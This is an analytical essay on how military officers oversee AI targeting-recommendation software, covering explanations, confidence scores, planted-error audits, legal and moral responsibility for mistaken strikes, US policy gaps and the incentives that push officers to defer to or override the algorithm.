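An explanation of the software's advice gives an officer something to check. If the software flags a house because a certain truck visited it twice, an analyst can look for the truck in other footage. Source data made the Israeli personnel less averse to the software, but that doesn't show they became better at telling good advice from bad.

*The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), a study for the US National Intelligence University, found that experienced professionals were more accurate when an AI adviser explained its recommendations in more detail. They were also more accurate when they could choose the level of detail, whichever level they chose. Those who received more detail said they relied more on the advice, but they did not. This suggests that the explanations helped them decide when to follow the advice, or helped them think about the problem,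 rather than simply making them more obedient. The mismatch between what they said and what they did also shows why a headquarters shouldn't evaluate an explanation by asking officers whether they found it useful.

Other experiments have been less encouraging. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from AI. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, a deliberately biased AI model lowered hospital clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance.

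An explanation can mislead even if every fact in it is true. A system might label a man a suspect and display two reasons: he has changed his phone three times and moved house twice. An analyst could confirm both facts and become more confident, although thousands of displaced civilians have done the same. A better explanation would include how common the pattern is among people who are not fighters. It could also list the evidence against the recommendation, though only if somebody has collected it.

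If an officer has 60 files and each explanation takes three minutes to read, reading them all takes three hours, before the officer checks anything outside the system. If the officer doesn't have that much time in a shift, the explanations may only make quick approvals look carefully considered.

### Stated confidence

A confidence score takes seconds to read and could help an officer decide which recommendations to examine closely. The officers in Lushenko's study responded to a system's stated precision, and one of them wanted more than 95% accuracy from strike systems "without a human to hold accountable".

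People can adjust their trust to such scores without making better decisions. In a 2020 experiment, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy asked people to predict strangers' incomes with an AI's help. Participants who saw the AI's confidence scores relied on it more when the score was high and less when it was low. Their final answers were no more accurate, though, apparently because they knew little that could help when the score was low. A targeting officer with a low score and no other source would have the same difficulty, because she could see that she needed more evidence but someone would still have to find it.

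Most of the work in providing a confidence score goes into keeping it accurate, because analysts have to recheck it against known cases whenever the population or the enemy's behaviour changes. Otherwise the system may still display 90% when only 60% of its flags are right. An officer who uses high scores to decide which files to skip would then skip the files that most need checking. A warning that the system has little data from the district might help the officer more than a more precise score.

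A general statement of confidence in an adviser can also mislead. The West Point cadets more often followed advisers described as well tested, though these were right no more often than the rest. Displaying "extensively tested" on a screen can therefore increase reliance on a system without improving it.

### Judging before seeing the advice

If an officer sees the software's recommendation first, she may look only for evidence that supports it. A headquarters could instead show her the images and reports, ask for her judgement, and then show her the recommendation. She would then have a second opinion that is at least partly independent of her own, and would know that any file on which the two disagree needs more work.

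Some support for this comes from outside the military. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice on replacing ingredients in meals. One was to have them decide before they saw the advice. Together, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations alone did, but people tended to dislike the designs that helped most. In their West Point study, Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti (2025) that favours designs that encourage people to think critically about the output and verify it independently. The West Point cadets always answered before seeing the advice, so the experiment can't show whether that order helped.

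This method could also lead officers to repeat the Vincennes crew's mistake. Once the crew had decided that the contact was an F-14, they ignored later data that contradicted this or interpreted it to fit. An officer who has written down that a building is a command post may likewise defend her answer when the software correctly labels it a clinic. It might help if she also recorded how sure she was and what would change her mind, or if a colleague settled the disagreement.

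It is also the slowest remedy, because a person has to do the analysis the software was meant to spare them. If each file takes 20 minutes, 30 files take ten hours. No staff could do this for everyone a program scores in a city, so officers would usually start with people the software had already flagged, and they would know this even if they couldn't see the scores. Mixing in some unflagged files would keep officers from knowing which people had been flagged, but it would add still more work.

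### Accurate systems and planted errors

As a system improves, it makes fewer mistakes, so its users have less reason to look for them. After the Patriot shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane described the operators' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley writes that long periods of success make operators complacent, which fits what Lyell and Coiera found about constantly accurate aids.

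A classic experiment suggests that constant reliability is part of the problem. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people fly a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored it for faults. Participants missed more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, whether high or low, than when it alternated between the two. But they detected failures very well when monitoring was their only task. An officer who reviews files while answering calls and attending briefings may therefore miss errors that she would catch if she did nothing else.

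A more accurate system can let more errors through if officers check it less carefully. Suppose an older system gets 100 of 1,000 recommendations wrong and a wary officer catches 60 of the errors, leaving 40. A new system gets only 50 wrong, but the officer trusts it and catches only five, leaving 45. If the new system made only 20 errors and she caught two, 18 would remain, and the upgrade would be worthwhile despite her complacency. To tell whether an upgrade has reduced the errors that get through, an army needs to know how many errors its officers catch as well as how accurate the software is.

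Planted errors can measure whether officers notice a system's mistakes. Airport security services already add fictional images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and record whether screeners notice them. A headquarters could similarly insert false recommendations among the real ones, such as an old file with an altered address, and tell officers afterwards which ones they missed. This would give officers regular feedback, which war seldom provides. Heng, writing about decisions to go to war rather than about targeting, proposes internal audit trails and formal ways to challenge assumptions. A log of which evidence each officer opened would help explain why a planted error got through.

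People may also keep looking for errors when errors are more frequent. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that volunteers searching cluttered images for an object missed it 7% of the time when half the images contained one, but 30% of the time when only one image in a hundred did. Nobody appears to have published a trial of planted errors with officers who review targets, so the benefit for those officers is a reasonable guess.

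The amount of officers' time needed depends on how precise an estimate the army wants. Thirty planted files at half an hour each take 15 hours. If the officers catch 18 of them, the best estimate is that they catch 60% of such errors, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. An estimate accurate to within five points either way would require nearly 400 files. The estimate also applies only to the kinds of error that were planted, so officers who spot a wrong address may still fail to notice that a target's phone is being carried by his brother.

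The most serious danger is that a false target planted for an audit could reach a pilot. The software would have to block it before anyone assigned a weapon, and somebody would have to test that block as carefully as the rest of the system. Officers might also trust the system too little. If 50 of 1,000 real recommendations are wrong and the auditors add 30 false ones, officers see errors in nearly 8% of recommendations instead of 5%, so they need to know how many were planted. An officer who rejects everything would do perfectly on an audit that contains only errors, so the auditors would also have to include recommendations they know to be sound and count how many the officer rejects.

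## Who is responsible when an officer follows or overrides the algorithm

However well an army trains and audits its officers, they will approve some wrong recommendations, and people will die as a result. The family of a civilian who dies this way may want an explanation, compensation or a prosecution, and different people may have to provide each. For example, a state can owe compensation even when no officer deserves blame for the death.

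Philosophers usually set three conditions for blaming a person for a harm. The person must have had some control over it, so that a different choice would have prevented it or made it less likely. They must have known of the danger, or been able to discover it with reasonable effort. They must also have had a fair chance to act otherwise. Because people can meet each condition to different degrees, they can be more or less to blame.

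### One death and four candidates for blame

Suppose an air strike kills a pharmacist in his car. A decision-support system had scored him 86 out of 100 for membership of an armed group, because his phone had often been in the group's safe houses. He had bought the phone second-hand from a fighter a month earlier. A colonel had allowed staff to propose anyone who scored above 80 as a target, after a test in which one in ten such people turned out to be civilians. The company that built the system had warned in its manual that scores were unreliable for phones that had changed hands. A captain saw the score, a picture of the car and a ninety-second countdown, and approved the strike.

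The captain had control, because the strike needed her approval, but she knew little about the phone. Nothing on her screen showed its history, and the record of the sale was in a police database that took twenty minutes to search. Whether she had a fair chance to do otherwise depends on what would have happened if she had refused. If the pharmacist was driving home, she could have let him go and searched the database that night. In that case, the lack of time excuses her for not knowing the phone's history, but not for approving the strike without knowing it. If the car was speeding towards a checkpoint full of soldiers, people might have died if she had waited, and she deserves much less blame. She also deserves much less blame if her orders did not really allow her to refuse.

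The colonel had months to decide, and he knew the error rate. If his staff attacked 200 people under his rule and reviewers caught none of the errors, he could expect about 20 of the dead to be civilians, although he could not know which. Relying on officers like the captain to catch the errors is a good defence only if he gave them the time and records to do it. He was also better placed than the captain to connect the police database to her screen.

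The developers told the army that second-hand phones caused errors, but they could also have put a warning on the screen, where an officer in a hurry would see it. If they had hidden the fault to win the contract, they would deserve much more blame and the colonel less. Even then, it might be hard to say which developer was at fault, since one engineer may have chosen the phone data and another may have tested it. Blanchard and Bruun call this the "many hands problem", and note that with decision support, the choices that are hard to trace to one person can come early in the targeting cycle, long before anyone considers an attack.

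The three conditions fit a state badly because a state has no mind. International law still holds it responsible for what its armed forces do and requires it to repair the harm from violations. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians who died on Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. No member of the Vincennes crew had faced a court martial. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would pay for civilian harm even from lawful attacks. The pharmacist's family would then receive money without having to prove that anyone committed a crime, but they might still never learn why he died.

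Blaming one of these people does not reduce the blame the others deserve. The colonel's rule is just as reckless whether or not the captain was careless.

Suppose instead that the system had given the pharmacist a score of 12, and the captain had overridden it on an informant's word. The colonel's threshold would have played no part in the death, and the captain would have had the low score as a warning. Her override might still have been reasonable if the informant was usually right and the system had performed poorly in that district.

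The officer might also override a correct recommendation to attack, and the man she spared might kill two soldiers the next day. The law of armed conflict does not require her to attack every lawful target, so she has probably not broken it. She may still have to explain her decision to her superiors and the soldiers' families.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. People normally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible because that person controls what it does. But a machine that learns can change its behaviour after it leaves the factory, in ways that neither the maker nor the operator can predict. Matthias argued that blaming them for what they could not control would be unjust, and that society must either give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

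In "Killer Robots" (2007), Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could make unexpected choices, the commander could not control those choices, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow thought an army could fight justly only if somebody could be held responsible for the deaths it caused, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

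Neither argument applies easily to software that only gives advice. Sparrow's aircraft attacked without asking anyone, whereas the captain could have said no. Blanchard and Bruun write that humans are responsible for legal judgements about an attack and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine. This makes clear who must answer for the judgement, but it does not establish that the person had enough time or information to deserve blame.

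Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed for a failure they had little control over. In Elish's account, the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 illustrates the idea and its limits. A self-driving Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but kept changing how it classified her. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators criticised Uber's oversight of its drivers but also found that Vasquez had been looking at her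 phone. She deserved some of the blame but may have received too large a share of it.

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, describes a commander who could end up in the same position. He receives a recommendation from an ally's model with a stated confidence of 0.94. He has ninety seconds to decide, and his legal officer has thirty seconds to advise him. He did not build the model and cannot fully audit it. In the story the strike goes well, but he keeps thinking about it for six months. The article reminds officers that they can say no, and points out that published Australian doctrine does not yet set the standard by which anyone would judge the commander.

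The article also suggests procedures for units. In one, the operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's name and the source of the data, and the commander acknowledges each. In another, the legal officer asks five questions. If there were only thirty seconds to decide, each question and its answer would have to fit into six. These scripts would create a good record of what the commander had accepted, but if he could not check any of it, the record would mostly make him easier to blame. The article's proposal for a second officer to authorise the riskiest strikes is more promising, if the second officer has evidence the first one lacks.

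With decision support, blaming someone unfairly seems a more likely problem than having no one to blame. In the pharmacist's case, the colonel meets the conditions better than the captain, but the captain's name is on the approval. A real responsibility gap could still arise if everyone had behaved well. For example, the developers might have tested for second-hand phones, the colonel allowed plenty of time, and the captain checked a sales record that turned out to be false. The same can happen when a human analyst makes an honest mistake.

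Software makes targeting errors harder to investigate. An inquiry can ask an analyst why she suspected someone, but it may be unable to reconstruct why a model flagged that person, and so unable to tell whether the error was unavoidable or negligent. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, describes an approach to autonomous systems in which a continuous archive records outputs, decisions and operators' inputs. A similar archive would help with decision-support software too, especially if it also recorded who set the threshold for flagging people and what that person knew.

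### Why a fatal mistake is often not a war crime

The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. The captain aimed at a man she believed was a fighter. Under the statute, a mistake about the facts excludes guilt if it means the person lacked the required intent, so an officer who carelessly but sincerely mistook a civilian for a fighter would probably not be guilty of this crime.

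Some courts have not required a definite intention. In its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, a general who commanded the siege of Sarajevo, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of wilfully attacking civilians. Dorsey and Moffett write in their Lieber Institute article that relying on AI does not absolve commanders, and that civilian harm from mistaken strikes could amount to war crimes. In a particular case, that may depend on whether the court treats recklessness as enough.

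The colonel's intent is harder to classify than the captain's. If one target in ten is a civilian mistaken for a fighter and the errors are independent, the chance that 100 strikes will include no such mistake is about 1 in 38,000. He can be practically certain that his rule will kill civilians, yet sincerely believe in each strike that the target is probably a fighter. A prosecutor could argue that he knew civilians would die in the ordinary course of events. His lawyer would reply that he never directed an attack at anyone he thought was a civilian.

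Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The colonel can therefore be guilty under this doctrine only if the captain committed a crime. If she made an honest mistake, a prosecutor would have to charge him for something he did himself, such as setting the threshold.

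Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, the legal basis for the proposals in The Cove's article, go somewhat further by requiring commanders to prevent and suppress breaches of the law, including those that are not war crimes. Failing to take feasible steps to verify a target can be such a breach. A colonel who learned that his officers were approving people without looking at the evidence, and did nothing, would be violating this duty, though discipline would be more likely than an international trial. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the protocol or the Rome Statute, but customary law still binds both.

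Armies rarely prosecuted people for mistaken strikes even before they used algorithms to help choose targets. The American military disciplined 16 people for the strike on the hospital in Kunduz but brought no criminal charges, because it concluded that the errors were unintentional. It punished nobody for the 2021 strike in Kabul. An algorithm may make it easier for an officer to show that a mistake was honest, but the requirement of intent would protect many officers who did not use one.

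### What American policy leaves out

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. According to a Department of Defense summary, designers must let people apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorise or operate the systems must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. Autonomous weapons that need senior review must pass it before development and again before the military fields them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an "urgent military need", according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

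The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems but, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*, not software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets. A drone that chooses one truck to attack may therefore need approval from some of the Pentagon's most senior officials, while a program that lists a thousand houses for pilots to bomb does not need that approval under the directive. The law of war still governs all of these strikes.

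It is also unclear whether a state must give this software the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. The ICRC thinks states must review the software when it is part of a weapon or influences how people use one, but Blanchard and Bruun report that states have not addressed the question systematically.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name a specific person as accountable for each engagement in which AI helped to select the target. Nobody could then avoid responsibility by pointing to the many other people involved. But if the named person were always the captain, the rule would create a crumple zone, with the captain taking the blame for other people's decisions. It would be fairer to name the person who set the threshold and the time limit as well. The two researchers also propose careful human review of every AI-generated target at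 each stage, which would help only if the army provided enough people to do it.

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. Its section on accountability covers free speech, surveillance and Americans' privacy, not wrongful strikes. The memorandum also rescinded a 2024 memorandum and its accompanying guidance, which had barred the use of AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack unless the AI was rigorously tested and overseen by trained staff.

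A week later, in a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire resulting from decision-support systems' recommendations, and which staff were responsible for reducing the harm such systems might do to civilians. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for tighter definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes the larger change of treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

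In June, committees in both houses of Congress approved relevant provisions in the defence bill for 2027. The House version would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about the use of force, including target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That wording would cover the system that flagged the pharmacist.

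The Senate version is more detailed. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that it would require systems to let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It would also require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central store of information on failures and near misses. These records could improve accountability more than the phrase about responsibility, because they would show an investigator what each person could have known. Liang describes the bill's passage through the full Congress as uncertain.

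### How people assign responsibility and feel it

In three survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans, *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) found that people blamed a drone operator less for a mistake that killed civilians when a machine did more of the work. This is indirect evidence against the idea that operators serve as crumple zones, since if they did, the public should go on blaming them even when machines do most of the work.

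This counts against the strongest version of Elish's argument, but operators might still receive too much blame. If a new system reduced an operator's control by three-quarters and the public blamed him only a quarter less, the blame would be more out of proportion to his control than before. The surveys also asked members of the public, whereas an officer's career depends on superiors and boards of inquiry.

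Research on cars gives Elish more support. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. When only one of them made an error, participants blamed that one more, but when both did, they blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. The pharmacist's death resembles the second situation, since the software produced a wrong score and the captain failed to catch it.

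Advice can also change what people think is right, which complicates the idea that the person alone decides. In *Robots in the moral loop*, 62 American cadets spent three months working with either a robot adviser or a human one. They then used a five-point scale to choose how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. Their adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing more civilians. After this advice, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human changed their answer. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again, 16 of them back to their original answer.

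The groups were so small that the true difference between robots and people could be as large as 25 percentage points in either direction, so the similar rates do not prove that they are equally persuasive. No group answered again without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds only because they had thought about the question for longer. Still, if advice changed even some cadets' answers, the people who decide what a system recommends have some control over the result. The cadets also kept some control, since about half did not change their answer after the first recommendation.

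Other researchers have measured the sense of agency, a person's feeling of having caused an outcome. They often ask people to estimate the time between an action and its effect, because people tend to judge the interval shorter when they feel they caused the effect. In 2012 Bruno Berberian and colleagues found that the sense of agency weakened as automation increased in a simulated flying task.

A 2025 experiment by Adriana Salatino and colleagues is closer to targeting. Military cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack when civilians might be at risk. One AI adviser favoured attacking and another restraint. The advice influenced decisions in the morally difficult cases, and cadets reported feeling less responsible when either AI was advising them. But the indirect measure of agency rose in the difficult cases. The cadets may have felt closely involved in what happened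 while believing they were less answerable for it. Feeling less responsible does not reduce a person's responsibility, and the captain could not use the feeling as a defence.

### Moral buffering and moral deskilling

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, warned in the 2000s that the design of a weapon's controls can create a "moral buffer". A screen already puts distance between the operator and the people an attack will harm. If the computer also recommends the attack, the operator can come to see the computer as accountable for it.

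In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer report on the Australian labelling experiment, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues treat buffering as a cause of over-reliance. On this account, an officer may defer to a system because sharing the blame protects her from guilt, even when deferring does not help the mission.

This explanation claims that people feel less responsible when a machine advises them, and that they rely on machines in order to feel less responsible. The results from Salatino's cadets support the first claim. There is much less evidence for the second, which the Australian experiment did not test. The Israeli personnel became more reluctant to use a machine's information as expected civilian harm rose. Buffering would suggest the opposite, but they may have thought a human officer would share the blame better. A direct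 test could offer officers advice they knew to be worthless and see whether more of them asked for it when a decision was likely to kill civilians.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues note that buffering may also benefit people by protecting them from moral injury, the lasting distress that can follow from taking part in something they believe was wrong. Dorsey and Moffett think moral injury among people who use these systems needs more research.

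Moral deskilling is the gradual loss of the ability to make good moral judgements. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, who raised the concern in the 2010s, argued that people develop this ability through practice, and that machines could take that practice away from soldiers. An officer who has spent five years approving an algorithm's scores may no longer notice a detail that should make her hesitate. She would then depend on the software even if she no longer trusted it.

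Nobody appears to have tested this on soldiers over the years it would take, but there is some evidence that people lose technical skills. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop, and spotting a growth is very different from judging whether an attack is justified. The Senate's defence bill would order the Pentagon to assess how AI affects "essential warfighter skills". The results would be relevant to Vallor's argument if the assessors counted judgement about targets as one of those skills.

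### When deferring is safer for the officer

An officer who fully understands her responsibility can still have good personal reasons to follow advice she doubts. Suppose her superiors impose a penalty of *A* for overriding correct advice and *B* for following wrong advice. If she thinks the advice has a probability *q* of being right, her expected penalty is (1 − *q*)*B* for following it and *qA* for overriding it. If she cares only about her career, she will follow it whenever *q* is greater than *B*/(*A* + *B*).

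| Penalty for overriding correct advice | Penalty for following wrong advice | She follows advice if its chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 9 | 90% |

With the penalties in the top row, she would approve an attack on a man she thought was 80% likely to be a civilian. An army that considers attacking a civilian nine times as bad as missing a fighter would need the penalties in the bottom row. Training her to estimate *q* more accurately would not solve this problem, because she already knows the advice is probably wrong.

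Penalties that are equal on paper can have the same effect if superiors discover one kind of mistake more often. Suppose they discover one in 20 mistaken strikes, because few people investigate who was in the car, but one in four missed fighters, because those fighters attack somebody. An officer who faces the same penalty for both mistakes would then follow any recommendation to strike that has more than a 17% chance of being right.

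Small administrative burdens also matter. If approving a target takes one click and rejecting it takes a fifteen-minute memo, an officer with 20 files left has a reason to approve the doubtful ones. The officers who described Lavender said their superiors complained about too few targets, which would add to the pressure to approve.

The best evidence that people punish overrides comes from medicine. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer had about 2,000 American adults judge a doctor whose patient was harmed. When an AI had recommended the standard treatment, doctors who accepted its advice faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. Doctors who rejected an unusual recommendation and gave the standard treatment instead got no similar protection. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to find against a radiologist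 who had missed a brain bleed if an AI had detected it. Military boards may judge officers differently, but an officer could reasonably fear being judged the same way.

An army can also make its officers too ready to override the algorithm. If it punished every civilian death severely and never asked about missed fighters, officers would reject nearly all the algorithm's advice, including good warnings about an attack on their own troops. Under a better rule, the army would judge an officer on the evidence available when she decided, regardless of the outcome, and require the same written reasons for following advice as for overriding it. Someone would have to read those reasons, or an officer could use the rule to protect an override based on prejudice.

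Commanders have their own reason to correct these incentives. If officers follow recommendations because refusing is risky, the colonel might take their high approval rate as proof that experienced officers trust the scores, and lower the threshold again.
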